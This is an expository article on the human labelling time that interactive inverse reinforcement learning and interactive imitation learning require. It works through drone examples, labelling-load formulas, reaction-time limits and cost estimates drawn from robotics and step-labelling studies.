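# The cost of human labels in interactive inverse reinforcement learning: fast control and slow decisions

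## What interactive inverse reinforcement learning asks of a person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from how the person behaves. These methods produce a reward function, which gives situations and actions a numerical score, and the machine then looks for behaviour that scores well. In interactive IRL, the person also gives input while the machine learns, by answering questions, correcting the machine, or judging what it has just done. Engineers use such methods when they cannot write the reward function by hand. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomous driving and robotics as areas with this problem.

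Interactive inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's time. For a controller that acts many times a second, labelling every step may be impractical even if giving occasional feedback is not. One view holds that the method takes too much time for such controllers but a reasonable amount where decisions are few and important, as in military planning. This view does not distinguish between labelling every step and giving occasional feedback. Judging whether either is practical requires knowing what the person does and how the machine uses the result.

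### From flights to a reward

Suppose, for example, that a small drone must reach a landing pad without flying over people. Its state is everything relevant to its next decision, such as its position, its speed and where the people are. An action is one steering command, and the policy is the rule the drone uses to pick an action in each state. One round of observing and acting is a time step, and the number of time steps per second is the control frequency, in hertz (Hz). If the drone acts at 10 Hz and needs a minute to land, the task takes 600 time steps, so its horizon, H, is 600.

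Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected total. IRL starts from the flights and works back to the reward. In the version that Suresh, in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_K φ_K(s, a)

Each φ is a measurable property of a state s and an action a, such as whether the drone is above a person, and each θ is the weight of that property. The program finds the weights in a loop.

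1. It records a pilot's flights and averages their features. Say the pilot spends 30 seconds in the air and none of them above people.
2. It guesses a set of weights.
3. It computes, by ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that scores well under those weights.
4. It runs that policy and averages the features again. Say the policy spends 20 seconds in the air, 5 of them above people.
5. It adjusts the weights. The policy spent more time above people than the pilot did, so the weight on that feature falls. It spent less time in the air, so the weight on flight time rises. The program then returns to step 3, and stops when the features match.

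### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Suppose the pilot flew only on mornings when the ground between the start and the pad was empty, and always flew straight. A reward that penalises flight over people explains those flights perfectly, but so does a reward that ignores people, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and it was a key issue for all three algorithms they proposed.

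More flights of the same kind do not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward remains unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the extent of the ambiguity for one standard class of IRL problems, with the environment and the starting conditions held fixed. The expert's behaviour stays the same if the reward changes only in situations that the expert never reaches, such as the crowded ground in the drone example. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds to the reward a term

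ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)]

where ψ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. If ψ is the distance to the pad, the drone gains a point for each metre it comes closer and loses one for each metre it moves away. Every flight from the same start to the pad then collects the same extra total, whatever the route.

Of the two kinds of ambiguity, potential shaping matters less because it never changes which policies are optimal, so a drone with a shaped reward still flies well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result, which dates from 1999. The ambiguity left by the empty ground matters more because the candidate rewards recommend different routes when a crowd first gathers there. Cao and colleagues try to resolve it with demonstrations from sufficiently different environments. Another remedy is to ask the person.

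### What one answer does

To learn from an answer, the program needs a model that links what people pick to what they want. People make mistakes, so the usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which a person picks better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward r picks option c from a set C as

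P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β stands for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows without limit the person always picks the best option, and each answer becomes a hard constraint on the reward. With only two options the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, long familiar to statisticians.

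Suppose the drone can fly a straight route in 20 seconds, 5 of them above people, or a detour in 30 seconds that avoids everyone. Candidate reward A deducts 0.1 points for each second of flight and 0.6 more for each second above people, so the straight route scores −5 and the detour −3. Candidate reward B deducts only the 0.1 points per second, so the straight route scores −2 and the detour −3. The program starts with even odds between A and B, shows the person both routes, and updates the odds when the person picks the detour.

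With β = 1, the probability of that answer is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 if A is right and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if B is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, about 3.3. The odds in favour of A rise from 1:1 to 3.3:1, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 77%.

The size of this update depends heavily on β. If the programmer had set β to 5, the same answer would have moved the odds to about 149:1, and at 0.1, to only about 1.2:1. Too high a value makes the program overconfident, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found through experiments and analysis that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges criticism of the model as a whole, though it remains widely used.

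The choice of question also matters. If the person had compared two routes that both avoid people, one taking 30 seconds and the other 35, the odds would have stayed at 1:1, because A and B predict the same answer.

### Why the questions come during training

A program that collects all its human input in advance and then trains alone can make mistakes that lead it to states no demonstration covered. For example, a drone that copies its pilot almost perfectly may still drift a little low and end up beside a building where the pilot never flew. The recorded commands don't cover that position, so the next mistake is more likely than the last one was.

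*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as H²ε mistakes over H steps once it is in control. For the 600-step drone and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 360 mistakes, against 0.6 if the errors did not compound. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of H.

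A learner with a reward function has some advantage over one that copies commands, because it can plan a way back from an unfamiliar state if it has a usable model of how the drone moves. But its reward for that state may itself be a guess, as in the example of the empty ground. Both learners lack human input about the unfamiliar states they reach, and neither can identify those states before the drone flies.

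The standard scheme for this is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. In the drone's case it works as follows.

1. The expert flies, and the program records every state together with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy to reproduce those actions.
3. The new policy flies. For every state on its path, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there. In the simplest version these labels have no effect on the flight under way.
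4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones, trains another policy on the whole set, and goes back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

A variant lets the expert fly part of the time in the early rounds, when the policy is poor and would otherwise collect labels in states it will soon stop visiting.

This labour makes the extra cost of the learned policy grow with uHε instead of H²ε. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states visited in training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the guarantee is much better than for plain copying. But u can be as large as H if one wrong command sends the drone into a tree, and then the guarantee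 is no better. The number of rounds the theory requires also grows nearly in proportion to uH, so a longer task needs more rounds as well as more labels in each.

In practice far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger with a human expert on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that a badly steered kart falls off. The program steered at 5 Hz while the kart's speed stayed fixed, and the expert gave the correct joystick position for each image. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. A policy that learned only from the expert's own laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. This was one track in one game, but the comparison held the amount of data equal and varied only where the labels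 came from.

Their other game, Super Mario Bros., took 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds. The labels came from a planning program rather than a person. The program had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, observe that DAgger's expert has usually been another algorithm, because relabelling every sample would be too much work for a person, at least in robotics. The hours a person would need depend on the control frequency and the time each label takes.

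### The forms that human input can take

DAgger uses only action labels, but a person can tell a machine about the task in several other ways. Jeon and colleagues noticed that many of these fit the noisily rational formula, as long as we can identify the options the person was choosing among. Nobody needs to have listed those options. The table applies this idea to the drone.

| Form of input | What the person does | Options the person chose among |
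|---|---|---|
| Action label | Names the right command for one state | All commands available in that state |
| Correction | Drags the planned route away from a crowd | All changes the person could have made to the route |
| Intervention | Takes the controls for a few seconds | Letting the drone carry on, or taking over |
| Good-or-bad verdict | Marks a flight as good or bad | The flight shown, and the flight the person expected |
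| Comparison | Picks the better of two flights | The two flights |
| Partial demonstration | Flies a stretch from a state that the program selects | All flights possible from that state |

For an action label, the formula uses the value of an action including all its later consequences, because a single command rarely earns much reward by itself. The entry for interventions extends Jeon and colleagues' account of a person who switches a robot off. The decision to step in is evidence that the robot was about to do something worse than stopping. An intervention also produces a record of what the person did at the controls, and each step of that record can serve as an action label.

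A person has to know how to fly to name the right command but, as Welte and Rayyes note, needs only to recognise good flying to give a verdict or a comparison. Verdicts and comparisons give the machine less information about what it should do instead, so it has to find out more by trial. Corrections lie somewhere in between. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generally assumes that a demonstration is optimal, but requires only that a correction be better than what the machine showed. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes a still less demanding kind of correction, in which the person indicates the direction in which an action should change but not the amount.

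They also differ in who decides when the person has to act. In DAgger, the program requests labels. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when the machine drifts towards an unsafe state. The person doesn't have to label uneventful stretches of flight but still has to watch them. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) accordingly classes interventions and physical corrections among the more supervisory forms of input. A count of labels would leave out the time spent watching.

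### Learning a policy and learning a reward

DAgger is an interactive imitation learning method and never estimates a reward. In interactive imitation learning, human input during training changes the policy directly. Interactive IRL can use the same input to change the reward function, and then derives the policy from it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) makes this distinction.

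A robot arm that carries coffee shows how the reward version runs. In the set-up of Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, the arm first shows the path that is best under its current weights. The person pushes the path away from a laptop. The program compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights,

θ_new = θ_old + α [φ(corrected path) − φ(shown path)]

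where α sets the size of the step. Features that the person increased gain weight, features that the person decreased lose it, and the arm plans a new path. The ambiguity of demonstrations returns here in miniature. If a table stands next to the laptop, the push also moves the cup away from the table, and the program concludes that the person wants it to avoid both, when the person may have been perfectly happy with a path over the table. Losey and O'Malley therefore had the program keep track of how uncertain each weight is, and choose the next situation so that the person's correction would reduce the uncertainty most.

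The two approaches also measure error differently. Suresh explains that imitation is meant to reduce mismatches with the expert's actions, while IRL is meant to find behaviour of equal value. A drone that passes the crowd on the left where the pilot passed on the right differs from the pilot at dozens of time steps, but its route may be just as good. A learned reward can also be useful in new places. The pilot's commands wouldn't help much at another landing pad, but a penalty for flying over people still applies there.

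Some authors use the term "interactive IRL" differently. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a learner that acts in the same environment as the expert and infers the expert's reward from how the expert responds, like a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. The pedestrian labels nothing, so there is no labelling time to consider.

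When a person does give labels, their work can be the same under both approaches. Someone who must name the right command for 600 successive states makes 600 judgements, whether the program fits a policy or a reward to the answers. In IRL, the computer does the additional work of computing a new policy each time the weights change.

Researchers who learn rewards this way report the same shortage of human time. Because demonstrations take up people's time, Bajgar and colleagues have the program select the situations in which a demonstration would be most informative. They request longer stretches of behaviour, whereas most earlier work of this kind requested one action in one state at a time. Park (2026) writes in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that the number of queries in assistive robotics is often limited by the burden of running a controller on a person,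 measuring the body's response and collecting the person's feedback. Letting a robot practise in the real world also takes up human time, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) list supervision and resets among its demands in *Physical AI*.

Much of the evidence on how long labelling takes comes from interactive imitation learning. Its estimates of the time needed for one label also apply to interactive IRL, since the person sees the same screen and answers the same question. The number of labels needed may differ, because an answer that changes the reward weight on flying over people affects the drone's behaviour wherever there are people, while an action label directly affects the drone's behaviour in one state, and in others only as far as the policy generalises.

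## How many human hours it takes to label every step

The labelling load is the number of seconds a person spends labelling for each second that the machine runs:

L = f × q × t

Here f is the number of decisions the machine makes per second, q is the share of those decisions that the program asks the person to label, and t is the number of seconds the person spends on each label. If the person labels every step, q is 1.

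A controller that acts at 100 Hz takes 3.6 million steps in 10 hours. If each label takes 0.8 seconds, the load is 80, and labeling every step takes 800 hours, or 20 forty-hour weeks. At 4 seconds a label, the load is 400 and the work takes 4,000 hours, about two years in a full-time job. One person can keep up with the controller only if the load is 1 or less, which at 0.8 seconds a label means at most 1.25 decisions a second.

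Both label times come from experiments, but neither experiment timed a person naming the right command for a robot. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured an average of 0.8 seconds a frame for a person who watched a slowed-down video game and blocked bad moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the quickest time, about 0.1 seconds, for the very simple judgement of whether a simulated robot had hit an obstacle. Even at that speed, labelling every step of a 100 Hz controller takes ten hours for every hour it runs.

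Labelling takes much less time for a slow controller. The drone's 600-step landing takes 8 minutes to label at 0.8 seconds a step and 40 minutes at 4 seconds. At 0.8 seconds a step, all 20 rounds of the kart-racing experiment take 4.4 hours to label and the 5 rounds that were nearly enough take a little over an hour, so labelling every step is quite practical at that scale.

### What current robots would require

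Robots in recent research papers typically act 50 to 100 times a second. The quadrotor in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) acts at 100 Hz, and each of its policies trained for 6 million steps. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) acts at 90 Hz, the rate of its camera, and trained for 17 million steps. Two Unitree humanoids act at 50 Hz. The H1-2's expert policy in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) trained for about 300 million steps, and each G1 policy in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained for about 369 million.

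The last two columns of the table convert the step counts into hours of robot operation and hours of labelling.

| Machine | Control frequency | Training steps | Robot time | Labelling time at 0.8 s a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 100 Hz | 6 million | 17 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Racing drone | 90 Hz | 17 million | 52 hours | 3,800 hours |
| H1-2 humanoid | 50 Hz | 300 million | 1,700 hours | 67,000 hours |
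| G1 humanoid | 50 Hz | 369 million | 2,000 hours | 82,000 hours |

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so one person would need about 41 years to label the G1's training. The humanoids act half as often as the quadrotor, but their totals are far higher because they trained for much longer.

A person labelling a policy has to judge only the policy's own decisions, so only those steps belong in the calculation. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026), the policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second, while the simulator updates the physics 1,000 times a second and holds each target for 20 updates. Counting the physics updates would make the labelling load 20 times too high. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), each action of the learned policy stays in force until the next one, while a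 lower-level controller runs at 500 Hz.

### Steps that nobody has to watch

The 82,000 hours are an accurate price for labelling every training step, but they say little about what interactive learning has to cost. The claim that the method takes too much human time tends to merge three different counts:

- the steps a program simulates while it searches for a good policy
- the steps a person watches
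- the labels a person gives

Simulated steps take computing time. The H1-2's expert policy trained in 4,096 copies of a simulator at once, with a formula that rewarded it for walking at the commanded speed. The quadrotor in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) trained for 100 million steps on each racetrack. At 0.8 seconds a step, a person would need 22,000 hours to label the steps for one track. The simulator renders about 6,000 frames a second, so it can render 100 million in under five hours. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a walking policy that trained in 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

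Interactive IRL further widens the gap between simulated steps and labels because the computer has to find a new policy whenever the reward weights change. If a person answers 20 questions and the program simulates 300 million steps after each answer, it simulates 6 billion steps in total for 20 labels.

Christiano and colleagues make a narrower version of the claim about human time, writing that it would be prohibitively expensive to use human feedback directly as the reward when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their own method collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The high cost therefore applies when a person scores everything the machine does.

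Watching takes more human time than simulation and less than labelling. It lasts at least as long as the machine runs, and longer if the person needs it slowed down, but the person may have nothing to do for most of that time. In some designs, watching also produces labels. If the person's job is to stop bad actions, the program can label every action they let through as "safe".

### An early estimate from Atari games

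Saunders and colleagues used this design in 2017 and worked out how much human time it would take on harder problems. They wanted a program to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, which rules out ordinary trial and error. A person saw each state of the game and the action the program proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The computer stored every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action. A classifier trained on these records then took over the blocking.

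Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers had to define some. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. In each case the overseer could avert the catastrophe at the last moment and needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and judged every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours. The program then trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the classifier replacing the human overseers. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, but the classifier was unreliable in Road Runner, the harder game.

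The classifier for Road Runner learned from about 20,000 labelled frames, while the program trained for more than 16 million.

The researchers estimated the human time, C, as

C = t × N

where t is the time a person takes over one frame and N is the number of frames to label. This is the labelling load multiplied by the machine's running time, with every step labelled. They then split N into two factors:

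C = t × ρ × N_cat

N_cat is the number of catastrophic frames that the classifier needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of frames the person sees for each one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120. The product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

Only 120 of the roughly 20,000 frames showed a catastrophe, and catastrophes became rarer as the program improved. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and ρ, the number of frames per catastrophe, had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program this careful, the oversight would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which they give as 110 days of nonstop work. At forty hours a week, labeling for this simple rule would take more than 15 months.

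The human would spend most of those 110 days waiting for catastrophes, so the estimate is very sensitive to how often they occur. Four years later, Xu and colleagues used the same formula but made catastrophes more frequent. They sometimes started the simulated robot near the obstacle, and they withheld the penalty for hitting it so that the robot would not learn to avoid it too soon. The oversight took about 3 hours for a sliding puck and for a two-jointed arm, and about 5 hours for a four-legged walker, or roughly 108,000 and 180,000 labels at 0.1 seconds each. Someone with a real robot may not be able to start it beside a hazard at will.

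The other extrapolation by Saunders and colleagues concerned Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges. Learning programs of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the researchers wrote that overseeing them would take a person at least a year. At 0.1 seconds a frame, which they considered the human limit, it would take 116 days without a break, or about 1.4 years of full-time work. At the 0.8 seconds they had measured in Pong, it would take two and a half years without a break, or 11 years of full-time work. Their estimate is therefore right for someone who works normal hours, but it considerably understates the time needed at the measured speed.

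### Labels that a person produces by steering

All these estimates assume that each label takes the person additional time. That is true of labels that a program requests, as in DAgger, but while a person is steering, the computer records a label at every time step. A minute of steering yields 600 labels at 10 Hz and 6,000 at 100 Hz. Giving 6,000 labels one by one, at 0.8 seconds each, would take 80 minutes.

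The number of recorded labels depends partly on the sampling rate set in software. The system in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) records at a higher frequency while a person is in control than while the robot acts alone. The G1 humanoid's training used 127 clips of people walking, which the researchers resampled to 50 Hz to get 42,398 records, or about 14 minutes of walking. Resampling at 100 Hz would have doubled the number of records without any more walking, but it would not have doubled the information, since neighbouring records are nearly identical.

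Control frequency therefore has little effect on the human time spent on demonstrations and interventions, which depends mainly on how long people steer and watch. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 minutes for inserting a vent, and an hour for handling a cable. The times increased because the tasks were longer.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting a timing belt and assembling a computer motherboard. They usually began with 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, an operator could take over with a hand-held controller whenever the robot went wrong. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on the real robot, so an operator who watched all of it would have spent that long, plus the time for the demonstrations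 and for the examples that taught the system to recognise success. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time. In *UniIntervene* (2026), another system for robot arms, people controlled 14.6% of the robot's steps on average over five tasks, or just under 9 minutes in every hour.

The first drawback of recorded labels is that they can be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. When they corrected the robot, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled, and their actions were often a poor way to finish the task. A labeller who can stop and look at a still image might do better, but each label would take extra seconds.

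The other drawback is that steering only provides labels for states in which the person is in control. With DAgger, someone still has to label the states that the robot reaches by itself afterwards, and the hours in the table would come from this work. A team that relies on interventions instead replaces much of that labeling with time spent watching the robot.

Recording also takes a long time if the developers want a lot of data. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 10,000 hours is five years of full-time work. If the robots recorded at 50 Hz, those 10,000 hours would contain 1.8 billion labels, and requesting the same number at 0.8 seconds each would take 400,000 hours.

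### Whether the cost is prohibitive

Human time rises in direct proportion to the number of labels, and several people can share the work, so "intractable" is too strong a word for this workload. At 25 dollars an hour, say, the 800 hours for the 100 Hz controller would cost 20,000 dollars, which many laboratories could pay. The G1's 82,000 hours would cost about 2 million dollars. Delay can be as much of an obstacle as money. A team of 20 would need a full week to label 10 hours of operation, and in DAgger the program can't train its next policy until they have finished.

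Developers of language models have bought step labels on this scale. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to mathematical problems. A language model wrote the solutions, and human labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. OpenAI collected the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. For comparison, a controller at 100 Hz makes 800,000 decisions in about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

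The labelling probably took thousands of hours. In one sample record, a labeller spent 278 seconds on a solution and rated seven proposed steps, about 40 seconds each. If that were typical, the whole dataset would have taken around 8,800 hours. A single record is weak evidence for the average, but it does show that checking a line of mathematics can take far longer than checking a frame of Pong. In the second phase of the project, labellers saved some work by stopping at the first error in a solution, so even here they did not label every step.

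PRM800K shows that an organisation with enough money can buy hundreds of thousands of step labels, but not that a robotics team could use such labels equally well. A labeller can check whether a line of algebra follows from the last one, but a hundredth of a second of motor commands is seldom right or wrong by itself.

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid this expense. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes human step labels as "prohibitively expensive at scale", and *MM-PRM* (2025) calls them costly, slow and hard to scale up, particularly where the labellers must be experts. One common replacement is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a program takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If six out of eight succeed from the third step but only one out of eight from the fourth, the fourth step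 is probably a mistake. The method requires a known right answer but no human to read the steps.

Other projects use a second language model to label the steps. In *ScalePRM*, this model checks each step without access to the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions step checkers that learn from formal verification tools, but it replaces the learned checker with exact tests that a program can run.

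People still check samples of the automatic labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a project on finding software bugs, researchers inspected 450 step labels and corrected 46 (about 10%). For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains language models to search for information before they answer, people labelled 50 examples and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the steps. A further check compared the labelling model with a more advanced one. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.82 on final answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on the reasoning in between. The automatic labels are thus least dependable for this intermediate reasoning, which is also the hardest part to judge from the outcome.

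Robots can use some of the same methods. Monte Carlo estimation works in a simulator, where the program can restart from the same state repeatedly, but it is slow and sometimes impossible on a real machine. Amin and colleagues start from one human label per attempt at the task, which records the outcome, and people can also add corrections. A model trained on these outcomes predicts how much longer the task will take from any point. The program uses the predictions to score every time step by its action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would usually do in the same state.

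## Why a person cannot judge fast control as it happens

Hiring more labellers doesn't make any of them quicker. Someone who watches a machine live has to see what it did, decide whether that was right, and press a key or move a stick. Even when there is nothing to decide, seeing and responding take about a fifth of a second.

### Reaction time and control frequency

*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) timed 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 as they pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds (ms), of which the screen and mouse accounted for about 18 ms, leaving 213 ms for the person. Other large studies report averages of up to nearly 400 ms, probably partly because their equipment was slower. People respond slightly faster to sounds. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries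 to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy participants took a median of 209 ms to react to a sound and 250 ms to react to a visual signal.

A controller takes about 2 steps in 213 ms if it acts at 10 Hz, 21 steps at 100 Hz and 213 steps at 1,000 Hz. A faster button would not help much, because Woods and colleagues estimated from a separate finger-tapping test that people needed about 131 ms just to detect the bull's-eye. A 100 Hz controller takes 13 steps in that time. Their participants also knew that a bull's-eye would appear every second or two and had only one possible response. Judging whether a steering command was right takes longer, as the 0.8 seconds per frame in Pong suggests.

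The same person's reaction times varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 40 ms, so a program that subtracts a fixed delay of 213 ms from the time of each key press can still match it to the wrong step. An error of 40 ms is less than half a step at 10 Hz, but it is 4 steps at 100 Hz and 40 steps at 1,000 Hz.

The delay also limits how fast a person can correct a moving machine. Suppose gusts rock the drone from side to side, and the pilot pushes against each tilt 213 ms after it happens. If the drone takes 213 ms to swing from one side to the other, or about 2.3 full swings a second, every push arrives when the drone is leaning the other way and makes the tilt worse. The practical limit is lower when the gusts are irregular, because the pilot also needs time to choose a direction and the drone needs time to respond. A pilot can do better when the rhythm is regular, by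 anticipating the next swing. *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, mentions a related problem in aircraft called pilot-induced oscillations, which can arise when a pilot who is trying to steady the aircraft repeatedly overcorrects.

A 100 Hz controller acts about 43 times during one of those swings, so it can damp a wobble that a person would make worse. Drone pilots therefore usually choose only direction and speed and leave balancing to an onboard controller.

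### Which step a late verdict refers to

A person who gives good-or-bad verdicts doesn't have to keep the drone steady, but the verdicts still arrive late. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this delay in a system called TAMER. The person watches the program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program uses these key presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's verdict on action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest predicted verdict. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the consequences.

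Knox and Stone tried TAMER on two games. In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece a second, so people could easily judge each placement. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The program acted about every 150 ms, which was too fast for anyone to label single actions. They concluded that people can label individual steps if there are several seconds between them, but not if there are several steps a second. They did not measure the threshold between these speeds.

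For the faster game, TAMER divides each verdict among the recent steps. A step's share is the probability that the person was responding to that step:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t_end to x = t_start

Here f is the assumed distribution of the person's delay, and the step began t_start seconds and ended t_end seconds before the key press. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A 150 ms step inside this window gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit. At 10 Hz the window would hold 4 steps with 25% each, and at 100 Hz, 40 steps with 2.5% each. The program then compares its prediction for the weighted mixture of these steps with the person's verdict and corrects it.

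This was accurate enough for Mountain Car. Nineteen people trained cars for 20 attempts at a time. On average, their cars took less total time over the 20 attempts than two tuned versions of a standard reinforcement learning method, although one of these caught up after about five attempts.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to predict the verdicts, so that the program could learn from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. People tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their verdicts usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The paper therefore spread each verdict evenly over a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the key press (elsewhere it gives the lower limit as 0.28). The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so this window held about 76 steps.

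| Control frequency | Steps during one 213 ms reaction | Steps in the Mountain Car window (0.4 s) | Steps in the Bowling window (3.8 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 2 | 4 | 38 |
| 100 Hz | 21 | 40 | 380 |
| 1,000 Hz | 213 | 400 | 3,800 |

A narrower window includes fewer irrelevant steps but can miss the relevant one. Warnell and colleagues also tried a delay distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, in which most delays are under a second and actions more than 2 seconds old get only about 1% of the credit. The programs scored worse with it.

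In Deep TAMER, the program adjusts its prediction for each step in the window separately, moving each one towards the full verdict. If the program controls a drone at 100 Hz and issues one bad command among 379 harmless ones, a single press of the disapproval key counts against all 380. The harmless commands will also occur in windows that receive approval, so the errors can average out over many verdicts.

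In Deep TAMER's Bowling experiment, errors in matching verdicts to actions averaged out quickly. Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes and gave a verdict about every 25 steps. All nine programs at least matched their trainer's own score, and six beat it. But a throw in Bowling depends on only a few decisions: where to stand, when to release the ball and whether to spin it. Most of the other steps that a verdict is applied to don't affect the score, so the trainers were in effect judging whole throws. When a humanoid falls over, many of the last 380 commands may have contributed, and a late verdict doesn't identify which ones did. Deep TAMER is therefore good evidence that people can give useful feedback on a program that acts 20 times a second, but not that they can judge each of its actions.

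### Labels from a person who is not in control

DAgger requires the person to give the action they would have taken, which is more specific than a verdict. Kelly and colleagues argue that people do this badly when they are not in control, because they normally steer by watching how the machine responds. A driver turns the wheel, sees how sharply the car turns, and adjusts, but in the simplest version of DAgger the car never responds to the driver.

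In the version that shares control, a weighted coin toss at each time step determines whether the car follows the driver or the program. The car therefore responds to the driver's steering only some of the time, which can feel like a delay. Kelly and colleagues call this perceived actuator lag. Drivers who sense that they have lost some control often overcorrect, and the program records the exaggerated turn as the right action.

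Their own method, HG-DAgger, records labels only while the driver has uninterrupted control. They compared it with DAgger and with plain copying on a simulated road where the car had to weave between parked cars. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and generally added 2,000 in each of five rounds. In DAgger, the driver's share of control fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the last. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds.

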